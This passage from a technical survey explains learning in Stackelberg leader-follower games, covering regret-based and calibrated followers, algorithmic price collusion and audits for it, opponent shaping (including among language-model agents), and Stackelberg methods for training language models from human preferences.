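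A no-swap-regret algorithm limits the leader to its Stackelberg value in the long run. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, each action it plays is nearly a best response to the leader's average play in the rounds where it chose that action. The leader could have induced almost the same outcome by committing to that average as a mixed strategy, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. This holds for each of the learner's actions, and so for the whole game. The argument resembles von Stengel and Zamir's proof about correlated equilibria, with the learner's own actions in place of a mediator's recommendations.

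The limit may apply only after a very long time. In an example of Hartline's, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 0.01 if the leader plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader always plays Up and the learner mistakenly plays Left half the time, the learner's average swap regret is only 0.005, but the leader averages 0.5. In games where players have private information or move several times within a round, a learner must also meet stronger conditions than having no swap regret to be safe from exploitation.

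### Learning about a follower with a long memory

The search methods in the previous section work only if the follower responds to each mixture separately. A mean-based learner instead responds to the average of all rounds so far. After 1,000 rounds of good service, the seller needs 1,000 rounds of bad service to see how such a customer responds to a good-service rate of 0.5, and any comparable change after that takes even longer.

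*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which a leader practically cannot learn its Stackelberg strategy against a follower that responds to the whole history of play. To see each reply it needs to know about, the leader has to concentrate that history on a different action, which multiplies its length by a constant factor each time. The number of rounds needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions. Against a no-swap-regret learner, which is harder to exploit, the leader can learn its best strategy efficiently in the same games, because such a learner can't stay with an outdated reply for long.

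Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, give the leader a more modest goal. A mixture is an approximate local Stackelberg strategy if no mixture within a small distance δ would earn the leader more than εδ extra once the follower best responds. The leader can look for one by changing its average play gradually:

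1. While the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in its mixture, so the leader moves its average in the direction that raises its payoff.
2. When the reply changes, the average has crossed a border. The leader moves back, locates the border by binary search and continues along it.
3. When it can't improve further within the region, it searches nearby for regions with other replies. After finding a border, it searches only along that border, which makes very thin regions easier to find.
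4. If a neighbouring region offers more, it moves there. Otherwise it stops.

The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of actions but exponentially with 1/(εδ). In round t, the leader can shift its average by only about 1/t. The total shift therefore grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so doubling the distance roughly squares the number of rounds needed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable, using games in which the leader must pass through a long chain of small regions to reach the only local optimum.

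A local optimum may be much worse than the best commitment. In the quality game, a seller that starts with good service lowers its rate of good service until the customer is about to leave, and earns about 2.5. If it starts with bad service and no sales, raising the rate slightly only costs it money, so it stays there and earns 1. Security games don't have this problem, because every local optimum gives the defender its full Stackelberg value. The method also assumes that the regions aren't too small and that their borders don't nearly coincide. The condition on borders holds with high probability if small random errors affect the follower's payoffs.

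### Followers that forecast

A follower may also learn by predicting what the leader will do and best responding to the prediction. Its forecasts are calibrated if they match what happens on average. For example, on days when a customer forecasts a 70 per cent chance of good service, the service should be good about 70 per cent of the time.

A calibrated customer buys only when its forecast of good service is at least 50 per cent, so at least about half of its purchases bring good service, and the seller's average payoff can't exceed 2.5. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* proves that the Stackelberg value is the most a leader can average in the long run against any calibrated follower, and that the leader can reach it without initially knowing the follower's payoffs. The follower doesn't see the leader's strategy either, so both players have less information than in a textbook Stackelberg game,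 but the highest average the leader can reach is the same.

Calibration over a whole game doesn't stop the schedule in the opening example from working. A customer who forecast a 50 per cent chance of good service in every round would be perfectly calibrated after 1,000 rounds, even if the service was always good in the first half and always bad in the second. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* introduces adaptive calibration, which requires forecasts to be accurate on average within every stretch of rounds, with an error that shrinks as the stretch gets longer. A customer with adaptive forecasts would stop buying soon after the service turned bad, so the schedule would earn the seller only about 1.5 a round, while a steady mixture would still earn about 2.5. Adaptive forecasts also help a leader that is learning, because the follower reacts sooner to each new strategy.

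### When both sides are learning

So far the leader has known at least its own payoffs. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader and follower who must both learn from noisy rewards what their actions are worth. The leader chooses an action, the follower sees it and responds, and each then sees only its own reward. One example is a recommender system that learns what to suggest while the user is still finding out what they like.

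Donahue and colleagues prove that no pair of algorithms can guarantee both players their Stackelberg payoffs. In some games, at least one player falls short by a constant amount per round, however long they play. A game in which the leader has only one action shows why. Suppose one of the follower's two replies is worth 0.01 more to the follower than the other. If its rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, it has to try each reply about 54,000 times to identify the better one with 95 per cent reliability. Each mistake lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.01 but may lower the leader's by 1. For a game of any length, the difference between the replies can be so small that the follower never identifies the better one.

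Donahue and colleagues therefore use a benchmark that allows for small errors. It is what a player could get in the worst case if the other player's choices were up to γ short of optimal. They design algorithms for which both players' total losses relative to this benchmark grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithms can do better in general. Losses can be limited to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when the players agree on which outcomes differ substantially, even if they disagree on which are better.

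A leader facing these algorithms has to wait for the follower to learn before it can tell which action is best. Suppose a customer can see the level of service before buying but doesn't yet know what each level is worth, so it buys at random for a while. During this time, good service earns the seller 1 a round on average and bad service earns 2. If the seller settles on bad service because of these early results, it will earn 1 a round once the customer has learned to avoid it. If the seller instead ignores the early results and tries both actions again after the customer has learned, it will find that good service earns 2 and bad service earns 1.

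### Choosing an algorithm as a commitment

Donahue and colleagues take the players' algorithms as given. But choosing an algorithm before play begins is a commitment, and it can make a player a leader even if the player's algorithm follows in every round.

A no-regret algorithm isn't necessarily the customer's best choice in the quality game. It earns 1 a round against a seller that exploits it fully, no more than the customer would get by never buying. If the customer instead tells its agent that good service is worth 1.11, when it is really worth 2, the agent behaves like the deceptive customer in the previous section. It buys only if the rate of good service is high, here about 90 per cent. If the seller adapts, the customer gets 1.8 a round.

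The seller can also gain by misleading its own agent. Telling the agent that bad service pays 2 less than it does has the same effect as the fine described earlier, and each side gets 2 instead of 1.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat users' reports to their agents as moves in a "meta-game". They find that users generally have an incentive to misreport, and that the results can differ greatly from what standard analysis of the underlying game predicts. Unlike a deceptive follower, a user who misreports misleads only their own software, which then consistently pursues the false aim.

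The customer takes a risk by making a false report, because the result depends on the kind of seller it meets. If the seller provides good service 80 per cent of the time and never adapts, the misinformed agent refuses to buy, and the customer gets 1 a round instead of 1.6.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) compares algorithms across all the opponents a learner might face, assuming that each opponent knows the algorithm and plays optimally against it. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every such opponent and more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but many ordinary no-regret algorithms aren't, including some from the family that contains multiplicative weights.

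The paper describes an algorithm by its menu, the set of all long-run patterns of play that an opponent could bring about. The learner offers a menu by choosing an algorithm, and the opponent picks the item it likes best. The menu of a truthful customer's agent includes purchases with good service at least 50 per cent of the time, while the misinformed agent's menu includes only those with good service at least 90 per cent of the time.

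The misinformed agent also gives an opponent a new option, which is to provide good service almost 90 per cent of the time without a purchase. Suppose the provider is a clinic that receives a quality bonus but would rather not have patients. Good service earns it 1.5 without a patient and 1 with one, and bad service earns it nothing. Against a truthful agent, the clinic does best to provide good service every time, so the patient comes and gets 2. Against the misinformed agent, it provides good service just under 90 per cent of the time, and the patient stays away and gets 1. So neither agent dominates the other. Infinitely many algorithms are Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on which opponents the user expects.

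### High prices without threats

The pricing algorithms in Klein's experiment learned to respond to price cuts with a price war, and many economists regard such threats as essential to collusion. They take high prices without threats as a sign that some firm is failing to maximise its profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) shows that prices can be high even when neither seller makes threats and neither could earn more by switching to another algorithm.

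In their main model, two sellers have no costs, and the one with the lower price sells one unit, provided its price is at most 1. A monopolist would charge 1, while simultaneous play with small price steps brings the price close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Suppose the second draws a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.5. It then earns an average of 0.25 and the second seller earns 0.125, so the average price is 0.375.

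The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose it charges p or more with probability

$$\Pr(\text{price} \ge p) = \frac{1}{e\,p} \quad \text{for } p \text{ between } \tfrac{1}{e} \text{ and } 1,$$

where 1/e is about 0.37. It charges the full monopoly price 37 per cent of the time. The first seller now earns 1/e from any price in this range below 1. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just under 1 its best choice. The second seller makes the sale whenever it charges less than that, and it also earns about 1/e on average. The average price is therefore 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically for up to 200 possible prices, although their proofs guarantee much less.

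The second seller arrives later but is the Stackelberg leader in the pricing game, because it fixes its price distribution and the learner adapts. It cannot threaten the learner, since its prices don't depend on what the learner does. The learner benefits too. If the second seller earns c per round on average, it must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 per round on average by always charging c/2, so its no-regret guarantee means it earns at least about that much.

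If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm. The second seller gets its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can get against such a learner, and the first learns a best response to the second's fixed distribution. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the sellers choose them simultaneously. The same construction works in any repeated game that meets the conditions for a leader to reach its Stackelberg value. In the quality game, the equilibrium pairs a seller that provides good service slightly more than half the time with a customer's agent that has no swap regret.

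One reply is that a regulator could still detect the problem. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that the second seller would fail an audit for calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. That seller earned 0.37, but it could have earned almost 1 by charging slightly less than its rival, which charges almost 1 in nearly every round. If both sellers avoid swap regret, prices have to be competitive. The audit can't use ordinary regret instead, because two sellers can both avoid it while charging high prices.

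Such an audit penalises a seller for a policy that maximises its long-run profit, and it would also fail a seller that charges too much by mistake. Hartline accepts this, arguing that regulators can't tell a deliberate price leader from an ignorant one and should test whether each seller's behaviour is competitive. The test needs only observed prices and sales, not source code, but it may need a great many observations. With 20 possible prices, each tried at least 1 per cent of the time, and a permitted regret of 5 per cent of the highest price, Hartline's bound is on the order of a billion rounds. A market can also wrongly pass if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs, because high prices may look like those of a competitive seller with higher costs.

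Another objection is that two ordinary learners may not end up in this situation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices eventually become competitive. But their bound on the time this takes grows like $k^{3k}$ for k possible prices, which is about $10^{78}$ for 20 prices, so it gives little idea of how soon this happens. The theorem also leaves open why the second seller would choose such an algorithm when it could earn far more by pricing at random.

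The result may also be weaker in real markets. In the model, buyers buy the same total amount at any price up to 1, and no third seller can enter. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to buyers who don't all choose the cheaper seller, but they still keep total demand fixed. If buyers bought less as prices rose, even a monopolist would charge less than 1.

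## Leaders and followers trained by gradient descent and reinforcement learning

The leaders in the last two sections mostly chose from a short list of actions or randomized among them. Many learning agents instead adjust a number, or the millions of numbers in a neural network, in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the agent's payoff rises fastest. Whether such an agent ends up leading depends on which effects its gradient includes.

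### The leader's gradient

In the quantity duopoly, the first firm earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). If it treats its rival's output as fixed, the slope of its profit in its own output is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂. When both firms follow such slopes, they converge to the simultaneous-play outputs of 4 each.

A leader also has to count the effect of its choice on the follower's reply. Let $x$ be the leader's choice and $r(x)$ the follower's best response. At a best response, the slope of the follower's payoff is zero:

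$$\frac{\partial u_F}{\partial y}(x, r(x)) = 0.$$

This holds for every $x$, so differentiating it with respect to $x$ also gives zero. Solving for the slope of the response gives the first formula below, a case of the implicit function theorem. The second formula is the leader's full gradient:

$$r'(x) = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 u_F}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 u_F}{\partial y\,\partial x}, \qquad \frac{du_L}{dx} = \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial y}\,r'(x).$$

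In the duopoly, the second derivatives are −2 and −1, so $r'$ is −1/2. At outputs of 4 and 4, the leader's direct slope is zero. But if the leader produces one more unit, the follower cuts its output by half a unit, which raises the price by 0.5 on the leader's 4 units. The full slope is therefore 2, so the leader expands until it produces 6 and the follower produces 3.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) pairs a leader that uses this gradient with a follower that takes ordinary gradient steps. The follower has to learn faster to stay close to its best response. In the paper's duopoly simulation, the leader's step size in round k is 1/k and the follower's is 1/k^(2/3), so by round 1,000 the follower's steps are ten times as large. The firms have different costs and observe noisy gradients, but they still reach the Stackelberg outputs.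 Learning slowly is not enough to lead, however, because a slow firm that follows only its direct slope still ends up at 4.

### A local guarantee

Gradient steps can find only a local optimum, so Fiez and colleagues define a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. When each player chooses a single number, a pair $(x, y)$ with $y = r(x)$ is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

$$\frac{\partial u_F}{\partial y} = 0, \quad \frac{\partial^2 u_F}{\partial y^2} < 0, \quad \frac{d u_L}{dx} = 0, \quad \frac{d^2 u_L}{dx^2} < 0.$$

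Neither player can then gain from a small change, given that the follower adjusts to the leader. A large change in commitment may still be much better for the leader, and a large change in reply may be better for the follower.

Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader-follower process has no stable resting points other than Stackelberg equilibria. At any resting point of such a game, a small move by the follower does not change the leader's full gradient, so the test for stability separates into the two second-derivative conditions above. They warn that in other games the process may cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their convergence proofs assume either that the follower learns a single response to each leader strategy, varying smoothly with that strategy, or that play starts close enough to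 an equilibrium for this to hold nearby.

The quality game fails the smoothness condition because the customer's best response jumps from staying away to buying when the rate of good service reaches one half. Everywhere else, a small change in the rate doesn't change the customer's choice, so the seller's gradient contains only the saving from worse service. A seller that starts at a rate of 0.6 lowers it past 0.5, loses the customer, and continues to zero, where it earns 1.

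Reinforcement learners often get a small bonus for keeping their choices random, which smooths the response. Suppose the bonus leads the customer to buy with probability

$$b(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2p-1)/0.1}}$$

when the rate of good service is p. The seller then earns 1 − p + 2b(p), which has a peak of 2.27 at a rate of about 0.68. A seller that starts above 0.32 climbs to this peak. One that starts lower slides to zero and earns 1, because a small improvement in service attracts too few purchases to pay for itself.

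### Shaping the other player's next step

The leader's gradient treats the follower as having finished learning. Opponent shaping looks ahead to the next step of its learning instead. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA and published at a conference in 2018. The first player maximises its payoff after the second has taken one ordinary gradient step:

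$$u_1\!\left(x_1,\; x_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial u_2}{\partial x_2}\right).$$

The look-ahead rate η is the size of the step that the first player expects. The second player's step depends on $x_1$, so the first can differentiate through it to see how its own choice alters what the other learns. Yang and colleagues' learned incentives use the same chain rule with rewards in place of $x_1$. The published LOLA rule moves $x_1$ in the direction

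$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}.$$

It omits another term, for how $x_1$ changes the first player's sensitivity to the other's action. In the duopoly, the rule gives 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ + ηq₁. With η = 1/2 this equals the leader's gradient, and a shaper facing an ordinary learner ends up producing 6. Fiez and colleagues point out that the two rules coincide in general if the expected step is a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the second derivative. The follower's second derivative here is −2, so the matching rate is 1/2.

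| Learners in the duopoly | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| One shaper, η = 0.1 | 4.3, 3.9 | 16.5, 14.9 |
| One shaper, η = 1/2 | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| One shaper, η = 1 | 12, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Two shapers, η = 1/2 | 4.8, 4.8 | 11.5, 11.5 |
| Two shapers, η = 1/2, omitted term restored | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

A shaper that expects a small step gets only about a quarter of the leader's extra profit. One that expects too large a step increases its output until the price is zero.

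Two shapers do worse than two ordinary learners, and produce the same quantities as the two firms whose owners appointed managers. At outputs of 4 and 4, neither can gain by changing its output alone, but the shaping term still pushes each to expand. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape a naive learner and doesn't account for the other's shaping. The paper describes LOLA as inconsistent when the opponent is not a naive learner.

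*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the omitted term as part of a more stable method. Restoring the term alone worsens the outcome in the duopoly. A step with η = 1/2 moves a rival exactly to its best response, so each shaper chooses the output that a sole Stackelberg leader would, and their combined output drives the price to zero.

Mutual shaping can work much better when a player's strategy can depend on what the other player has done. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually cooperating after the other has cooperated and defecting after it has defected. Each agent's strategy makes cooperation more profitable for the other, so the other's learning step moves towards cooperation. A firm in the duopoly chooses only a quantity, so it cannot reward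 the other firm for restraint.

This success often doesn't carry over to neural networks. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* attributes the failures partly to LOLA's dependence on how a policy is parameterized. For example, if the second firm's software records output in tens of units, the same look-ahead rate implies a change in output 100 times as large. Likewise, a shaper can update differently in response to two networks that behave identically. This is a particular problem when the shaper has to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour, since behaviour doesn't reveal the parameters.

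*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, is model-free: it learns from the results of play and doesn't need the derivative of the other agent's update. The shaper gets the information it needs about the interaction from structured text prompts. The paper reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This depends on the other agent still learning. A deployed model with fixed weights can adapt only to the text in its context, so a shaper has much less opportunity to influence it.

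### Putting the follower's learning inside the leader's problem

A leader that cares about the follower's final behaviour can simulate the whole learning process instead of one step. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, turn this into a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. Each training episode runs as follows:

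1. The follower's learning algorithm starts afresh and queries the leader's policy, asking what it would do in various situations.
2. The leader's policy answers, and the follower adapts to the answers.
3. The leader and the adapted follower play the game. Only the leader's payoff from this stage counts.
4. The leader's algorithm uses that payoff to improve its policy, including the answers it gave in the first stage.

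The leader's policy may depend on what it has observed in the game, but not on earlier queries. Otherwise, a seller could provide good service while the customer was learning and bad service afterwards, and earn 3 from each sale. With this restriction, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the POMDP is also an optimal commitment against the specified learning procedure. The procedure need not reach an equilibrium, and the leader doesn't have to differentiate through it.

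Step 4 matters because the leader's answers affect its payoff only through the follower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an update based on the final play alone can lower the leader's payoff. In the smoothed quality game, for example, lowering the good-service rate from 0.5 appears to help the seller because the direct slope of its payoff is −1. The slope is +9 when the change in purchases is included.

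The theorem says which policy would be optimal, not that training will find it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tested the method in three settings:

- **Selling goods to buyers with private values.** The leader chose the order and prices of its offers using short messages from the buyers. The learned rules gave higher total welfare than the best standard rules without messages, for every number of buyer types tested.
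- **Running an online marketplace.** The leader decided which sellers to display while their pricing algorithms adapted. Its rules raised average consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 8.4 per cent compared with the best fixed price cap.
- **Trading ammunition in a version of the Atari game *Space Invaders*.** Making the seller the leader moved prices and payoffs in its favour, and making the buyer the leader did the opposite.

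A price cap is also a rule that the platform fixes in advance, so the marketplace result compares two forms of commitment. The 8.4 per cent gain comes from making the commitment more flexible, not from leading.

### Learning to lead without knowing the follower's payoffs

Computing the leader's gradient requires the second derivatives of the follower's payoff, and the Stackelberg POMDP requires a follower to train against. A company whose agent meets another company's agent for the first time may have neither. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Hi-C, that relies on experiments instead. Hi-C changes the leader's strategy slightly in a random direction, holds it there while the follower adapts, and estimates the gradient from the resulting payoff.

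A leader that estimates its gradient by trying different outputs must hold each one until the follower has adjusted to get the right value. Suppose the leader in the duopoly produces 4 and tries 4.1 and 3.9. If it holds each long enough, the follower settles at 3.95 and 4.05, and the leader earns 16.195 and 15.795. The difference of 0.4 over a change of 0.2 gives a slope of 2, which equals the leader's gradient. If the leader changes its output before the follower has reacted, it earns 15.99 in both trials, measures a slope of zero and stays at 4.

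Hi-C updates after each trial instead of comparing pairs of trials, so its estimates are very noisy. It divides the payoff by the signed change in output, which gives about 162 after a trial at 4.1 and −158 after one at 3.9. These average to the correct slope of 2, but the leader has to take small steps so that no single estimate changes its output too much.

Loftin and colleagues prove that Hi-C converges to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium under the same conditions as the method of Fiez and colleagues, provided that the leader holds each strategy long enough and the follower approaches its best response fast enough during that time. They work out a suitable schedule of commitment lengths for followers whose payoff has a single, sufficiently curved peak. It is hard for the leader to judge how long to commit if it doesn't know how fast the follower learns.

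They state that differential Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are equivalent in cooperative settings, where both players have the same payoff, but this is too strong. If both receive −x² − y² + 3xy, then x = y = 0 is a differential Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by moving alone. But if the leader chooses x = 1, the follower's best response is y = 1.5, and both receive 1.25 instead of 0. Leading can therefore help agents with identical interests leave a poor equilibrium, as taking turns did in the earlier coordination game.

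### Who leads, and in what order

Loftin and colleagues also describe a procedure for two identical learners to negotiate who leads while still learning the game. It suits games where both gain from having a leader, such as the price duopoly. In the quantity duopoly, a firm would have no reason to accept the follower's role, because it would earn 9 instead of the 11.5 it earns when both firms shape each other.

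With more than two agents, each can act after seeing the choices of those before it, so an agent in the middle both follows and leads. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, ask whether the order matters and how agents could learn a good one. They begin with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
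| Up | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the row player leads, it chooses Up, the column player responds with Left, and each gets 40. If the column player leads, the row player will choose Down whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Right and each gets 20. The quality game works the same way, with the seller as the row player.

For the general case, Liu and colleagues write the conditions that an optimal strategy must satisfy under two different orders. With n agents who each choose one number, these conditions give 2n equations in n unknowns. Usually no set of strategies satisfies them all, so changing the order changes the equilibrium.

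The order of moves does not affect the result when all agents have the same payoff, there is one best outcome and everyone optimises perfectly, because whoever moves first can start towards that outcome and the others will complete it. In Liu and colleagues' example of a shared-payoff game, both players get 10 whichever of them leads. If changing the order improves results in such a game, the reason must be that some orders are easier to learn.

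Liu and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Priority Adjustment, trains one policy to choose the order in which the agents act, based on the current situation, while the agents learn to act in that order. The ordering policy learns more slowly than the agents, much as a leader does in the two-speed methods above. In multi-agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks, they report better results than the existing methods they tested. These tasks measure how well the robot moves, so a higher score doesn't show that the agents reached a Stackelberg equilibrium or that any of them gained from leading the others.

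### Followers that have met only some leaders

All these methods rely on assumptions about the follower, and their guarantees cover different things.

| Method | What the leader needs | Assumption about the follower | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's gradient | The follower's second derivatives | It quickly reaches a smooth response | Convergence, to a local Stackelberg equilibrium in zero-sum games |
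| LOLA | The follower's parameters, or an estimate | It takes one ordinary gradient step | No convergence proof in the original paper |
| Hi-C | Its own payoffs and the follower's behaviour | It adapts fully during each commitment | Convergence to a local Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Stackelberg POMDP | A learning procedure to train against | It uses that procedure | The best policy, but not that training finds it |

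Training a new follower for every leader policy takes a lot of computation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also train a "meta-follower" on many leader policies. It receives the leader's answers to a small set of queries and responds without further training. This makes experiments like the Atari one practical, but the meta-follower may respond badly to a commitment unlike those it was trained on.

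Suppose a customer's network has trained only with sellers whose rate of good service was between 0.6 and 1. Buying was always right, so the network may have learned to buy no matter what the seller does. A seller that trains against this frozen network will discover that bad service earns it 3. When that seller meets a customer that can still learn, the customer stops buying and the seller earns 1. The leader's training makes this failure more likely because it searches for commitments with high payoffs, including those whose payoffs are high only because the follower makes a mistake. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their behaviour is frozen.

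A researcher can check for this by freezing the leader's final policy, training a new follower against it from scratch and comparing the results. In this example, the new customer gets 1 by staying away and the old one gets 0 by buying, so the old customer fell short by 1. With the new customer, the seller's payoff drops from 3 to 1. The size of a smaller shortfall would suggest how much margin to build into a robust commitment of the kind Gan and colleagues propose, although the new follower may also fail to find its best response.

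Gerstgrasser and colleagues verify that the followers' responses in their experiment with privately informed buyers form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, adapted to players with private information. This means that no buyer could gain much by switching to one fixed way of responding. The result is weaker than showing that every response is optimal, and it applies only to the tested rules and buyers. It does not cover followers that learn by a different method.

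### Training language models from preferences

Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model that gives every answer a score and then train the language model to score highly. A single score can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A.

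The scores then depend on which pairs the developers compared. If they never compared A with C, the reward model would put A first and C last. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for the equilibrium of a simultaneous game between two models, each rewarded for producing the preferred answer. When preferences form a cycle like this one, the equilibrium is to choose randomly among the answers.

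In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) have one model, the leader, write an answer. A second model, the follower, reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. In an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, the leader chooses A because 40 per cent of people still prefer it to the follower's reply, C. If the leader chose B, 35 per cent would prefer its answer to the follower's, and if it chose C, 25 per cent would.

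The follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just its probabilities, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium when both models are also penalised for moving away from their starting behaviour. Their training algorithm again lets the follower learn faster than the leader.

After training, the follower can revise its own answers. In the example, it would turn A into C, C into B, and B back into A. A user would therefore see all three answers within a few attempts, which helps if their taste differs from the average.

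Pásztor and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters against models trained by RLHF and Nash learning. The follower's answers consistently won more comparisons than those of both baselines, while the leader's did about as well as those of the Nash-trained model. Without further training, the follower also improved other models' answers. Its advantage comes partly from seeing a draft before it answers, which requires extra computation. The leader's result is the closer comparison for a single attempt, and it shows no clear gain from the Stackelberg method over Nash learning.

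The preference model that the follower learns to satisfy may be wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a leader and a follower to look for such errors. They train several preference models and measure how much the models' predictions differ. The leader writes an answer that should be easy to compare with others, and the follower writes an alternative on which the preference models disagree as much as possible. People could then judge these pairs to provide better training data. The leader is also trained, which prevents the follower from concentrating on weaknesses in one fixed set of answers.

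Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges steadily to the unique equilibrium when the models are small enough to store as tables of probabilities. The version for neural networks has only experimental support. In small experiments on new prompts, the trained pair produced a larger share of comparisons on which the preference models both disagreed strongly and, on average, favoured the wrong answer than the untrained starting models did. A synthetic judge, not people, decided which answer was right. The search can't find errors that all the preference models share, because they don't disagree on those.
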